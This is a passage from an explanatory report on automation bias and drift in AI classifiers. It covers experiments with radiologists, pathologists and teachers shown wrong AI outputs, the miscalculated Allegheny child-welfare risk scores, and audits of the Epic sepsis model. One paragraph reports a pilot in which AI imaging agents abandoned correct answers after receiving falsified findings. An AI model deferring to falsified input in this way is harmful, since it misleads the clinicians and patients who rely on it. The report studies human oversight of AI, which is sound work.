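Switching between manual and automated control seems to do little harm in itself. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people alternate between the two in ten-minute blocks on one of the three tasks, alongside a comparison group of six. They found no sustained loss of performance when people resumed manual control. They did not test long periods of automation, after which skills might have faded more.

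Manual periods could also help detect changes in a classifier's errors, a use the 1996 experiment did not examine. The organisation could keep the classifier running with its outputs hidden and compare its answers with the person's. This would provide a small audit covering misses as well as false alarms. In the gauge task, a single ten-minute block could show whether the automation's reliability was high or low, because it would have detected either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults.

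The same exercise would reveal much less at the bank. A reviewer who read 200 unflagged payments would have a 34% chance of finding at least one missed fraud before detection weakened and a 64% chance afterwards, so finding one would be weak evidence that the classifier had changed. Where real targets are this rare, a short spell of manual work may revive the habit of checking, but measuring misses usefully would require a much larger sample or artificial test cases, such as the images that airports insert into baggage scans.

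## Mammograms, tissue slides and student work: experts shown wrong AI outputs

Many participants in the simulator and laboratory experiments had only just learned their task. Organisations more often ask someone who could do the work alone, such as a radiologist or a teacher, to check a classifier. In four experiments published between 2023 and 2026, researchers showed such experts wrong outputs from real or pretend AI systems to test whether they would correct them on single cases. None of the experiments tested whether experts notice that errors have changed over time, although the first included an abrupt fall in the system's accuracy.

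### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard classification system that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram.

The first ten mammograms were for training, and all ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong, so the system's accuracy dropped from 100% to 70%. The training gave readers good reason to trust the system, because a system with 70% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time.

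These are the shares of mammograms that readers put in the correct category:

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, but the most and least accurate groups differed by 26 percentage points when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital therefore could not have told its stronger readers from its weaker ones while the system was working well.

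The averages cover the whole test set, so they do not show whether readers became more cautious as wrong suggestions accumulated. RSNA also notes that reading times fell during the experiment, which could have happened because readers checked less carefully or because they got faster with practice.

### What readers would have done alone

Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how well the radiologists read without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore mixes help with harm, as the drop in the chess experiment did. It would also include any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms. If the sets were equally difficult, the harm would depend on the readers' unaided accuracy:

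| Accuracy without AI, if it were | Gain from correct suggestions | Loss from wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 points | 20 points |
| 60% | 20 points | 40 points |
| 75% | 5 points | 55 points |

The benefit of experience is uncertain for the same reason. If inexperienced readers would have scored 40% alone and very experienced readers 66%, wrong suggestions would have lowered both groups' scores by about 20 points. Experience would have made readers more accurate but no less suggestible. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high, but some of those readers might have chosen too high a category without the suggestion.

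A later experiment included unaided readings. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. It had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and raised false alarms in another 14. The median results on those cases were:

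| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, among those the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases correctly cleared, among the AI's false alarms | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found about ten alone and only five or six with the AI. This is consistent with readers taking the lack of an AI flag as a sign that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they searched these cases slightly less with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That small a drop may not explain all the additional misses, and readers may also have looked at some cancers and dismissed them.

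The second row of the table is more surprising, because readers cleared more healthy cases when the AI had wrongly marked them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores beside the marks may have reassured readers.

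Another possibility is that readers were less inclined to recall patients on the second reading, which alone would lower the number of cancers found and raise the number of healthy cases cleared. The experiment cannot rule this out, because everyone read alone first and nobody read twice without AI. The 39% detection rate also shouldn't be generalized to ordinary screening, because 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong on nearly half of them.

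### Tissue slides and the right denominator

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by counting how often people give up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did this with 28 pathology professionals, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates, giving 560 aided assessments.

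An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the level required for one method of DNA sequencing. The AI was a working model trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues attribute these errors to covariate shift between datasets. The participants saw a fixed set of images and no change over time.

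In 38 assessments, a participant who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its incorrect output. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. In another 29 assessments, a participant who had been wrong without the AI was right after seeing its correct output.

That is the share of all aided assessments that went wrong in this way. It is not the chance that a person will follow wrong advice, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right and cases where the participant had been wrong from the start. Neither could produce this error. The chance of giving up a right answer is

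(first answer right, AI wrong, final answer wrong) / (first answer right, AI wrong)

Rosbach and colleagues report only the numerator, 38. They also report 234 assessments in which the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate, but that number is not the missing denominator. For example, if the true figure is 50%, an AI estimate of 35% is worse than a participant's 45%, yet both are on the correct side of the 25% cutoff.

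Still, the design gives a rough lower limit. All 28 participants assessed every image, so each image on which the AI was wrong contributes 28 assessments. If the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for at most ten images, the denominator is at most 280 and the chance is at least 14%, twice the reported rate. It is higher if the AI was wrong on fewer images or if some participants were wrong at first:

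| Images on which the AI was wrong | Assessments with wrong advice | Chance if all first answers were right | Chance if 80% were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 14% | 17% |
| 6 | 168 | 23% | 28% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% | 42% |

Rosbach and colleagues published their participants' data, so other researchers could count the exact denominator.

The numerator may also need correcting, because some of the 38 changes could be ordinary variation. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

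Participants' average error fell from about 14 percentage points when they worked alone to about 12 with the AI, even though harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones 38 to 29. Both results can be true because the count excludes improvements that do not cross the 25% line.

The choice of denominator is especially important when a classifier's errors change over time. Suppose reviewers are right alone in 80% of cases and give up a right answer 40% of the time when the AI is wrong. If the AI errs on 10% of cases, these reversals make up 3.2% of all decisions. If it errs on 30%, they make up 9.6%. An organisation that tracked this figure might conclude that its reviewers had become more gullible, when only the classifier had changed. The 7% in the pathology study is similar to the 6–11% that a 2012 review found in other medical fields, but for the same reason this similarity means little unless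 the systems in those studies were wrong about equally often.

In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) used the correct denominator in a small pilot that tested AI agents in place of human readers. One agent gave up its right answer in 3 of 15 eligible cases (20%), but it had requested the false finding in only eight of them. In those eight cases, the rate was 37.5%. Similarly, researchers should not count a human reviewer as resisting an output that the reviewer never looked at.

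### Time pressure: how often and how far

Rosbach and colleagues gave participants only ten seconds per image for half of the assessments. Right answers became wrong equally often with and without the time limit, 19 out of 280 times in each condition. With so few events, the study could have missed a moderate increase.

Final estimates were wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with the time limit and 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. This difference of 8.4 points could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 6 points even if we treat all the cases as independent.

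There is firmer evidence that participants moved further toward the AI's estimates when they had less time. The researchers measured this on a scale from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it fully. Someone who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 20% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017). Both averages include good and bad advice. Participants' overall accuracy with the AI was not clearly worse under time pressure.

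### Marks that were too harsh or too lenient

Experts may not fully correct a wrong answer even when the right one is easy to work out. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one piece of student work each. Every teacher saw a list showing which of the work's five answers were correct, along with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a human colleague or an AI system.

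For some teachers, the work had four correct answers and deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. For others, it had one correct answer and deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The outcome was the distance between the teacher's own mark and the fair one:

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
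| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the mark was too harsh. The label made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient. That second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), but a combined analysis also found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

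Random assignment makes this good evidence about the label's effect, but the study cannot show how much the suggested mark itself influenced teachers, because every teacher saw one. Some teachers might have given 4 points to student work that had one correct answer even without a suggestion, for example as credit for effort.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers accept harsh AI marks more readily because harshness makes a marker seem competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the marker's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated human markers as more able than AI, whether the marks were harsh or lenient.

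These results suggest that teachers might correct an AI marker's errors differently if the errors drifted from lenient to harsh while staying the same size. But each teacher saw only one error, so the experiment cannot show whether teachers would notice the change.

### What expertise protects against

An expert can form an independent judgement and compare it with the classifier's output. This probably helped the very experienced radiologists, who reached the correct category after a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Expertise helps less if the expert does not look closely at a case, as may have happened with the cancers that the AI missed in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Experts can also give their own judgement too little weight. The teachers could work out the fair mark from the list, but on average they missed it by more than a point.

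Experience did not consistently protect against wrong AI outputs across the experiments. Among the pathology professionals, the measure of reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15 years. The total difference between the least and most experienced was 0.18, although only two participants had less than five years' experience. Among teachers, the effect of the AI label did not clearly vary with years of teaching. The effect was statistically clear among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

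Relying less on AI is also not always better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight on average and that the predictions did not improve their performance. Counting how often people abandon right answers would not reveal this underweighting. Researchers can measure both problems if they have people's answers from before the advice. Some of the displays in "Road inspection by drone and other interface tests: displays that help people catch errors" also require these initial answers.

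### From single errors to drift

In an editorial on the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might overlook changes after a software update. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that she recommended each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. Her recommendation is expert advice, not a finding of the experiment.

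The results of Dratsch and colleagues suggest that a hospital might miss drift if it only counted how often its readers disagreed with the AI, so such tests may be necessary. Inexperienced readers gave a wrong category, and so disagreed with the AI, in about 20% of cases where its suggestion was correct. When its suggestion was wrong, they gave the correct category in about 20% of cases. If they copied the AI in the rest of those cases, they would disagree with it about 20% of the time however often it was wrong. Disagreements would become more common as the AI got worse only if readers sometimes rejected a wrong suggestion in favour of another wrong category.

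By the same calculation, very experienced readers would disagree with the AI in 20% of cases if it were wrong 10% of the time, and in 26% if it were wrong 30% of the time. An ideal observer who knew both rates would need about 335 mammograms on average before these disagreements gave 20-to-1 evidence that the AI's error rate had changed. The observer would need only about 20 if given the correct category for every mammogram.

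## Child-welfare calls: workers shown miscalculated risk scores

Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw wrong risk scores while making real decisions about families. A software fault produced these scores, whereas in the experiments with mammograms, tissue slides and student work, researchers chose which AI outputs the experts saw. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether the workers followed the wrong scores. The fault seems to have been present from the tool's launch in August 2016, so the study concerns a lasting difference between the tool's errors in testing and in use. Workers had no change to notice until the county repaired the fault.

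### What call workers decide

When someone reports suspected neglect or abuse, a call worker takes down the details and recommends whether the county should investigate, or "screen in," the report. A supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the researchers left those out.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the worker a score from 1 to 20 to help with this decision. For each child, it estimates the probability of a placement outside the home, and of another hotline call, within two years. The worker sees the highest resulting score among the children in the report. If any child's placement score is at least 18, the tool also raises a "mandatory screen-in" flag, although a supervisor can still decide against an investigation.

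Workers also have the caller's account and can search county records on the family, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), workers receive the score only after entering the details of the report.

### A fault that hid family histories from the tool

The tool queried county databases for its inputs while the worker was handling the report, and some queries wrongly returned zero. The tool could therefore score a family with several earlier cases as if it had none. Missing records usually lowered the score, but they could also raise it. For example, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families, so a missing benefits record could raise such a family's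 score.

The researchers later recalculated each score from corrected inputs and compared it with the score displayed to workers. The recalculated scores are imperfect estimates of the intended ones because some records changed for ordinary reasons after the call, such as when investigators identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a revised analysis with the same title, covered 10,946 reports up to December 2017. By their count, the displayed score was too low in 53% of reports, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most errors were small, and the score was off by more than 5 points in 10% of cases.

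### Decisions at the same displayed score

If workers had simply followed the score, they would have screened in reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a large difference. These are the results for displayed scores from 11 to 15:

| Displayed score | Reports screened in | Screened-in reports that led to services |
|---|---|---|
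| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | around 30% | 15% |

The last column shows how often the county opened a case for the family after an investigation. Investigators could not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Workers seemed to correct less when scores were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 14,475 reports, adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the month. Workers were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report when its score was too low than when the same score was correct (95% confidence interval about 10 to 14). When the score was too high, they were 4 points less likely (about 2 to 5). Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that workers may care more about avoiding a missed child than an unnecessary investigation, or that scores that are too high are harder to recognise.

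### Correcting a score without suspecting it

These differences could arise even if no worker ever suspected a faulty score. Suppose a worker rates each family's risk from the call and the records, on the same scale as the tool, and then averages that rating with the displayed score:

| | Worker's own rating | Displayed score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, correct score | 12 | 12 | 12 |
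| Family B, score too low | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| Family B, if the score were correct | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The worker treats family B as riskier than family A despite their identical scores, but this doesn't show that the worker noticed an error. The worker would do the same if the score were correct and the caller had mentioned something the tool did not cover. The wrong score also does harm, because it lowers family B's average by two points. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results show that workers used other information, but not that they recognised faulty scores or were unaffected by them.

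Some workers may have made up their minds before seeing the score. In a county survey, more than 60% of respondents said they rarely or never went back to the records after a high score, in some cases because they had already searched them. In late 2017, overwhelmed staff sorted calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool, sometimes a week or two before.

To measure the harm from a wrong score, researchers would need to know what workers would have done with the right one. Fogliato and colleagues came closer to this by comparing reports with the same intended score. These are the odds relative to reports with a correct display, with 95% confidence intervals:

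| Displayed score | Odds of screening in | Odds that a screened-in report led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 1.7 times (1.5–1.9) | 2.8 times (2.3–3.3) |
| Too high | 1.2 times (1.1–1.3) | 1.2 times (0.97–1.6) |

Workers probably investigated more of the calls with scores that were too low because the fault did not affect families at random, rather than because the low scores themselves prompted investigations. Families with long histories had more records that could be lost, and they may have been at higher risk than other families with the same intended score.

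This can hide harm. Suppose workers would have screened in 75% of the affected reports if they had seen the correct score, but screened in only 65% because the score they saw was too low. If they screened in 55% of other reports with the same correct score, they would seem to have overcorrected, even though the error kept one in ten affected reports from being investigated.

The displayed score does seem to have influenced workers somewhat. Cheng and Chouldechova found that each additional point in the score was associated with a screening rate 0.8 percentage points higher among senior workers and 1.1 higher among junior ones. If the score caused this increase, a score 5 points too low would have reduced the chance of an investigation by about 4 to 5.5 percentage points.

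Their figures also show a stronger link between scores and decisions after the repair, at 1.9 points per score point compared with 0.6 before. A corrected score would agree better with a worker's own reading of the records even if the worker ignored the score, so the stronger link doesn't establish that workers noticed the improvement. The county had also introduced a new version of the tool a few months before the repair.

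### Missing flags and false flags

The fault affected flags much more in one direction than the other:

| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag intended | 891 | 1,958 |
| No flag intended | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool missed 69% of the reports it was meant to flag, but 96% of the flags it raised were correct. A supervisor who checked only the flagged reports would have found few errors.

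Among reports that should have been flagged, workers screened in about the same share whether or not the flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that this held even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on false flags is weaker and less reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that workers screened in 57% of falsely flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. The 57% figure is based on only about 41 false flags, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Fogliato and colleagues compared falsely flagged reports with similar unflagged ones. The odds of being screened in were about 2.4 times as high for the falsely flagged reports (*p* = 0.02, above the study's cutoff of 0.01), and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Both findings could be right, since workers may reject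 some false flags and still follow too many.

### How long the fault lasted

Cheng and Chouldechova report that workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until 1 February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. Yet in a survey from the tool's first seven months, nearly three-quarters of call workers said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Some told a supervisor or contacted technical staff. The percentages suggest that about 18 workers responded to the survey.

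When a score seemed wrong, workers had little reason to suspect the software, because a 12 in place of a 16 looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. They had never seen the tool work properly, and they got no immediate feedback because it made predictions about the next two years. Some also doubted scores for other reasons, such as the tool not accounting for a family's recent progress. By contrast, within about four months the county fixed an early problem that gave newborns a score of 0, which was plainly a mistake because the scale starts at 1.

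De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the fault was found some time after the launch, but not who found it or how. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged in 2019 that its initial quality checks had been insufficient. Before the launch, researchers had checked the tool's calculations on historical data, but such a test could miss a fault that appears only with live data. The county also discovered that some inputs came from tables that staff filled in only later in the process. It does not link this to the miscalculated scores, though an empty table would explain the zeros.

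The tool's inputs also drifted during use when the categories for mental-health diagnoses changed. Analysts had to detect this manually, and by 2019 the county was developing automatic alerts for such changes.

An audit could have exposed the miscalculated scores quickly. Only 22% of the scores were correct, so recalculating the scores for three random reports from complete records would have had a 99% chance of revealing at least one mismatch. An analyst would then have had to rule out ordinary updates to the records as the cause.

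### Why workers could depart from the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was important that workers could still look up the correct records. The fault affected the inputs to the tool but not the records on the workers' screens. If the screens had used the same faulty queries as the tool, workers would have had only the call to rely on. Workers also had an average of 25 to 35 minutes per call, which gave them time to look.

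De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether experience from before the tool had also helped. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, 16 junior workers who had started after the launch, and 49 temporary workers. For reports without a flag, a score that was too low was associated with a rise in screening of 14 percentage points among senior workers, 15 among junior workers and 14 among temporary workers, with no clear difference between the groups (*p* = 0.91). Workers therefore did not need experience of the job without the tool to respond to these errors, although the junior workers may have learned from colleagues who had it.

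Workers' discretion probably mattered too, because in the tool's first version they needed no special approval to recommend investigating a report with a low score. The second version, introduced in November 2018, made not investigating the default if the score was under 11 and all the children were aged 12 or older. A score that is too low may now be harder to correct, since someone has to override that default, but none of these studies tested this. The studies also cannot separate a worker's judgement from that of the supervisor, who may have caught errors that the worker missed.

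### Which decisions were errors?

So far, "too low" and "too high" have meant below or above the intended score, but that score can itself be a poor guide to risk. At launch, the placement model had an area under the curve of 70%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later placed outside the home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. Cheng and Chouldechova say that they studied patterns in decisions, not the quality of those decisions.

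Critics also question whether the intended score is fair. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) presents the group's work with the American Civil Liberties Union. According to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, the tool's design choices, including the lack of any way to amend past data, amounted to policy decisions.

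This objection affects how we interpret racial differences. At the same displayed score, workers screened in reports about black children 3.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the gap almost disappeared when they accounted for the direction of the score error, because the displayed scores for white children were more often too high. The miscalculation explains the gap only if the intended scores are a fair measure of risk for both groups.

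Whether an investigation leads to services is a more independent measure, because investigators do not see the score. But it is available only for reports that workers screened in, so it cannot be used to identify children they wrongly screened out. Later placements and repeat calls are also imperfect measures, because an investigation can affect whether they happen.

People have also drawn opposite conclusions from how often staff overrule the flag. Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, cited a county figure that staff dismissed 30% of the highest-risk cases as baseless, and considered the tool's error rate unacceptably high. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead treated frequent overrides as evidence that workers did not follow the tool blindly. In 2019, when staff were investigating only 61% of flagged reports, the county was considering stronger measures to make decisions match very high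 and very low scores.

The county argued that many of the overruled flags concerned older children who, according to hospital data, faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, even though the allegations did not sound like abuse to staff. Hospital records are useful evidence because the hotline's decisions do not determine what goes into them. However, they measure a child's risk, while call workers have to decide whether an investigation is the right response. The county suggested that other support might suit these children better.

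## Sepsis alerts: drift in hospital use and the audits that reveal it

An analyst in Allegheny County could have checked a risk score by recalculating it from complete records, but a hospital that wants to check a sepsis alert has to know whether the patient really had sepsis. The answer may come late, depend on how sepsis is defined, or change with treatment. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its history includes a lasting gap between reported and actual accuracy, a surge in alerts at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and a new version of the model.

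### The model at Michigan Medicine

Every 15 minutes, the model turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, describes the score in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Michigan flagged patients at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

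*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the scores with actual cases of sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its flags were correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Staff were already treating many of the 843 correctly flagged patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so about one flag in 38 could have been useful to staff.

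Epic responded that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis cases, and the model already missed 67% of them. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

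The figures cover a single period, so they are evidence of a gap between testing and use, not of drift. A small audit would have revealed how much the model missed. About 54 in every 1,000 unflagged stays involved sepsis, so a doctor who reviewed 100 random unflagged stays would have found about five missed cases.

### The surge of April 2020

The hospital's AI governing committee switched off the sepsis alerts after nurses complained about their volume, which Singh says felt untenable to them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* later measured that volume across four health systems, including Michigan:

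| Week, counted from the first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11 |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived. In the first of those weeks, total daily alerts across the hospitals had not yet risen, but alerts per patient had. A hospital that tracked alerts per patient could therefore have seen the change earlier than one that waited for complaints about the total.

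Some of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left sicker patients in the wards. But even if none of the 3,525 patients who were no longer there would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to 14 alerts per 100 patients, or 953 a day. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from sicker patients, extra false alarms, or both. The study did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell how many came from each. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but the published counts do not establish this.

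### Version 2

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received treatments or medical tests. If the score rises only after doctors suspect an infection, it can't help them find the cases they have overlooked.

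Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of model, built from many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Three evaluations appeared in 2026: *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues), and a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues).

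| | Hospital visits | Area under the curve | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four of the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 remained useful when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis (0.80–0.90). But across the three evaluations, between 74% and 89% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

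Updating the model also changes what its scores mean. With version 2, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that kept its old threshold, or copied another hospital's, could get a very different mix of misses and false alarms.

Staff may also experience many more false alerts than these figures suggest, because the model scores each patient repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Muting alerts for eight hours after each flag lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers think an early false alert often muted a later one that would have been correct.

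Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's performance for each week from March to August 2024 and found no drift. During that period, the model's settings did not change and clinicians could not see its scores, so the result doesn't cover the effects of an update or a change in how staff respond to alerts.

### Why the right answer is hard to obtain

Some outcomes take a long time to appear. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital learns about a failure a month late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests monitoring an earlier outcome, such as survival for five days, as a warning signal.

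Sepsis also has no settled definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three common ones to the same 198,494 visits. They counted 5,832 cases with a definition used in clinical research, 2,366 with one based on hospital quality reporting, and 3,881 with one designed for public health surveillance. The area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. If a hospital changed definitions between two audits, it could mistake the resulting change in measured performance for drift in the model.

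Treatment decisions can add sepsis cases to the record or leave them out. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help make the patient a recorded case, so the alert looks correct. If the model doesn't flag a patient's sepsis and staff don't recognise it either, the patient is counted as not having it, and the miss doesn't appear in the data. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis was as common after the new model was introduced as before, which suggests that the alerts had not created many extra recorded cases.

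The opposite happens when treatment prevents the predicted outcome. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, show that a good model can then look bad. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients as being at risk of organ failure, and the treatment that follows a flag prevents half of the failures:

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff treat flagged patients |
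|---|---|---|
| Organ failures among 1,000 flagged patients | 300 | 150 |
| Organ failures among 9,000 unflagged patients | 200 | 200 |
| Apparent precision | 30% | 15% |
| Apparent detection rate | 60% | 43% |
| Failure rate among unflagged patients | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The model is the same in both columns, but saving patients makes it look worse in the hospital's records. A hospital that judged it by those records might retrain it or switch it off.

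One remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of patients, but those patients may come to harm. Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how many outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding that number to the outcomes observed. In the example, this gives (150 + 150) / 1,000, which is the true precision of 30%. The method worked in their simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no one can test whether that estimate leaves out an important difference between treated and untreated patients.

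The last row of the table, outcomes among unflagged patients, is more robust because it stays usable as long as the model affects care only through its flags. That assumption would fail if staff took the lack of a flag to mean a patient was safe and, for example, examined unflagged patients less often than they did before the hospital adopted the model. More of those patients might then suffer organ failure even though the model had not changed.

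### How retraining can entrench errors

Hospitals often respond to drift by retraining the model on recent records, but the old model has influenced those records. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) describes the "prediction paradox", in which a prediction changes people's behaviour and that change makes the prediction wrong.

Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of organ failure, and the model flags anyone above 20%. Staff give these patients extra treatment, and their recorded rate of organ failure falls to 15%. A model retrained on these records puts their risk at 15% and stops flagging them. If staff then stop giving the extra treatment, the risk returns to 30%.

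Missed cases can have a longer-lasting effect. Imagine two equally large groups of patients, one with fever and one without, each with 100 cases of sepsis. The old model mostly flags fever, so staff take cultures from 90 of the septic patients with fever and 40 of those without. If a diagnosis requires a culture, only those cases are recorded. A model retrained on these records will estimate that sepsis is less than half as common without fever, and will flag even fewer patients without it. Staff may then take cultures from only 25 of the septic patients without fever, and the next retraining will lower the estimate again.

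Testing the retrained model on the same records would not expose the problem, because the 60 missed cases count as healthy in those records too. The hospital needs diagnoses that did not depend on the model's flags, such as those made by doctors who review a random sample of patients.

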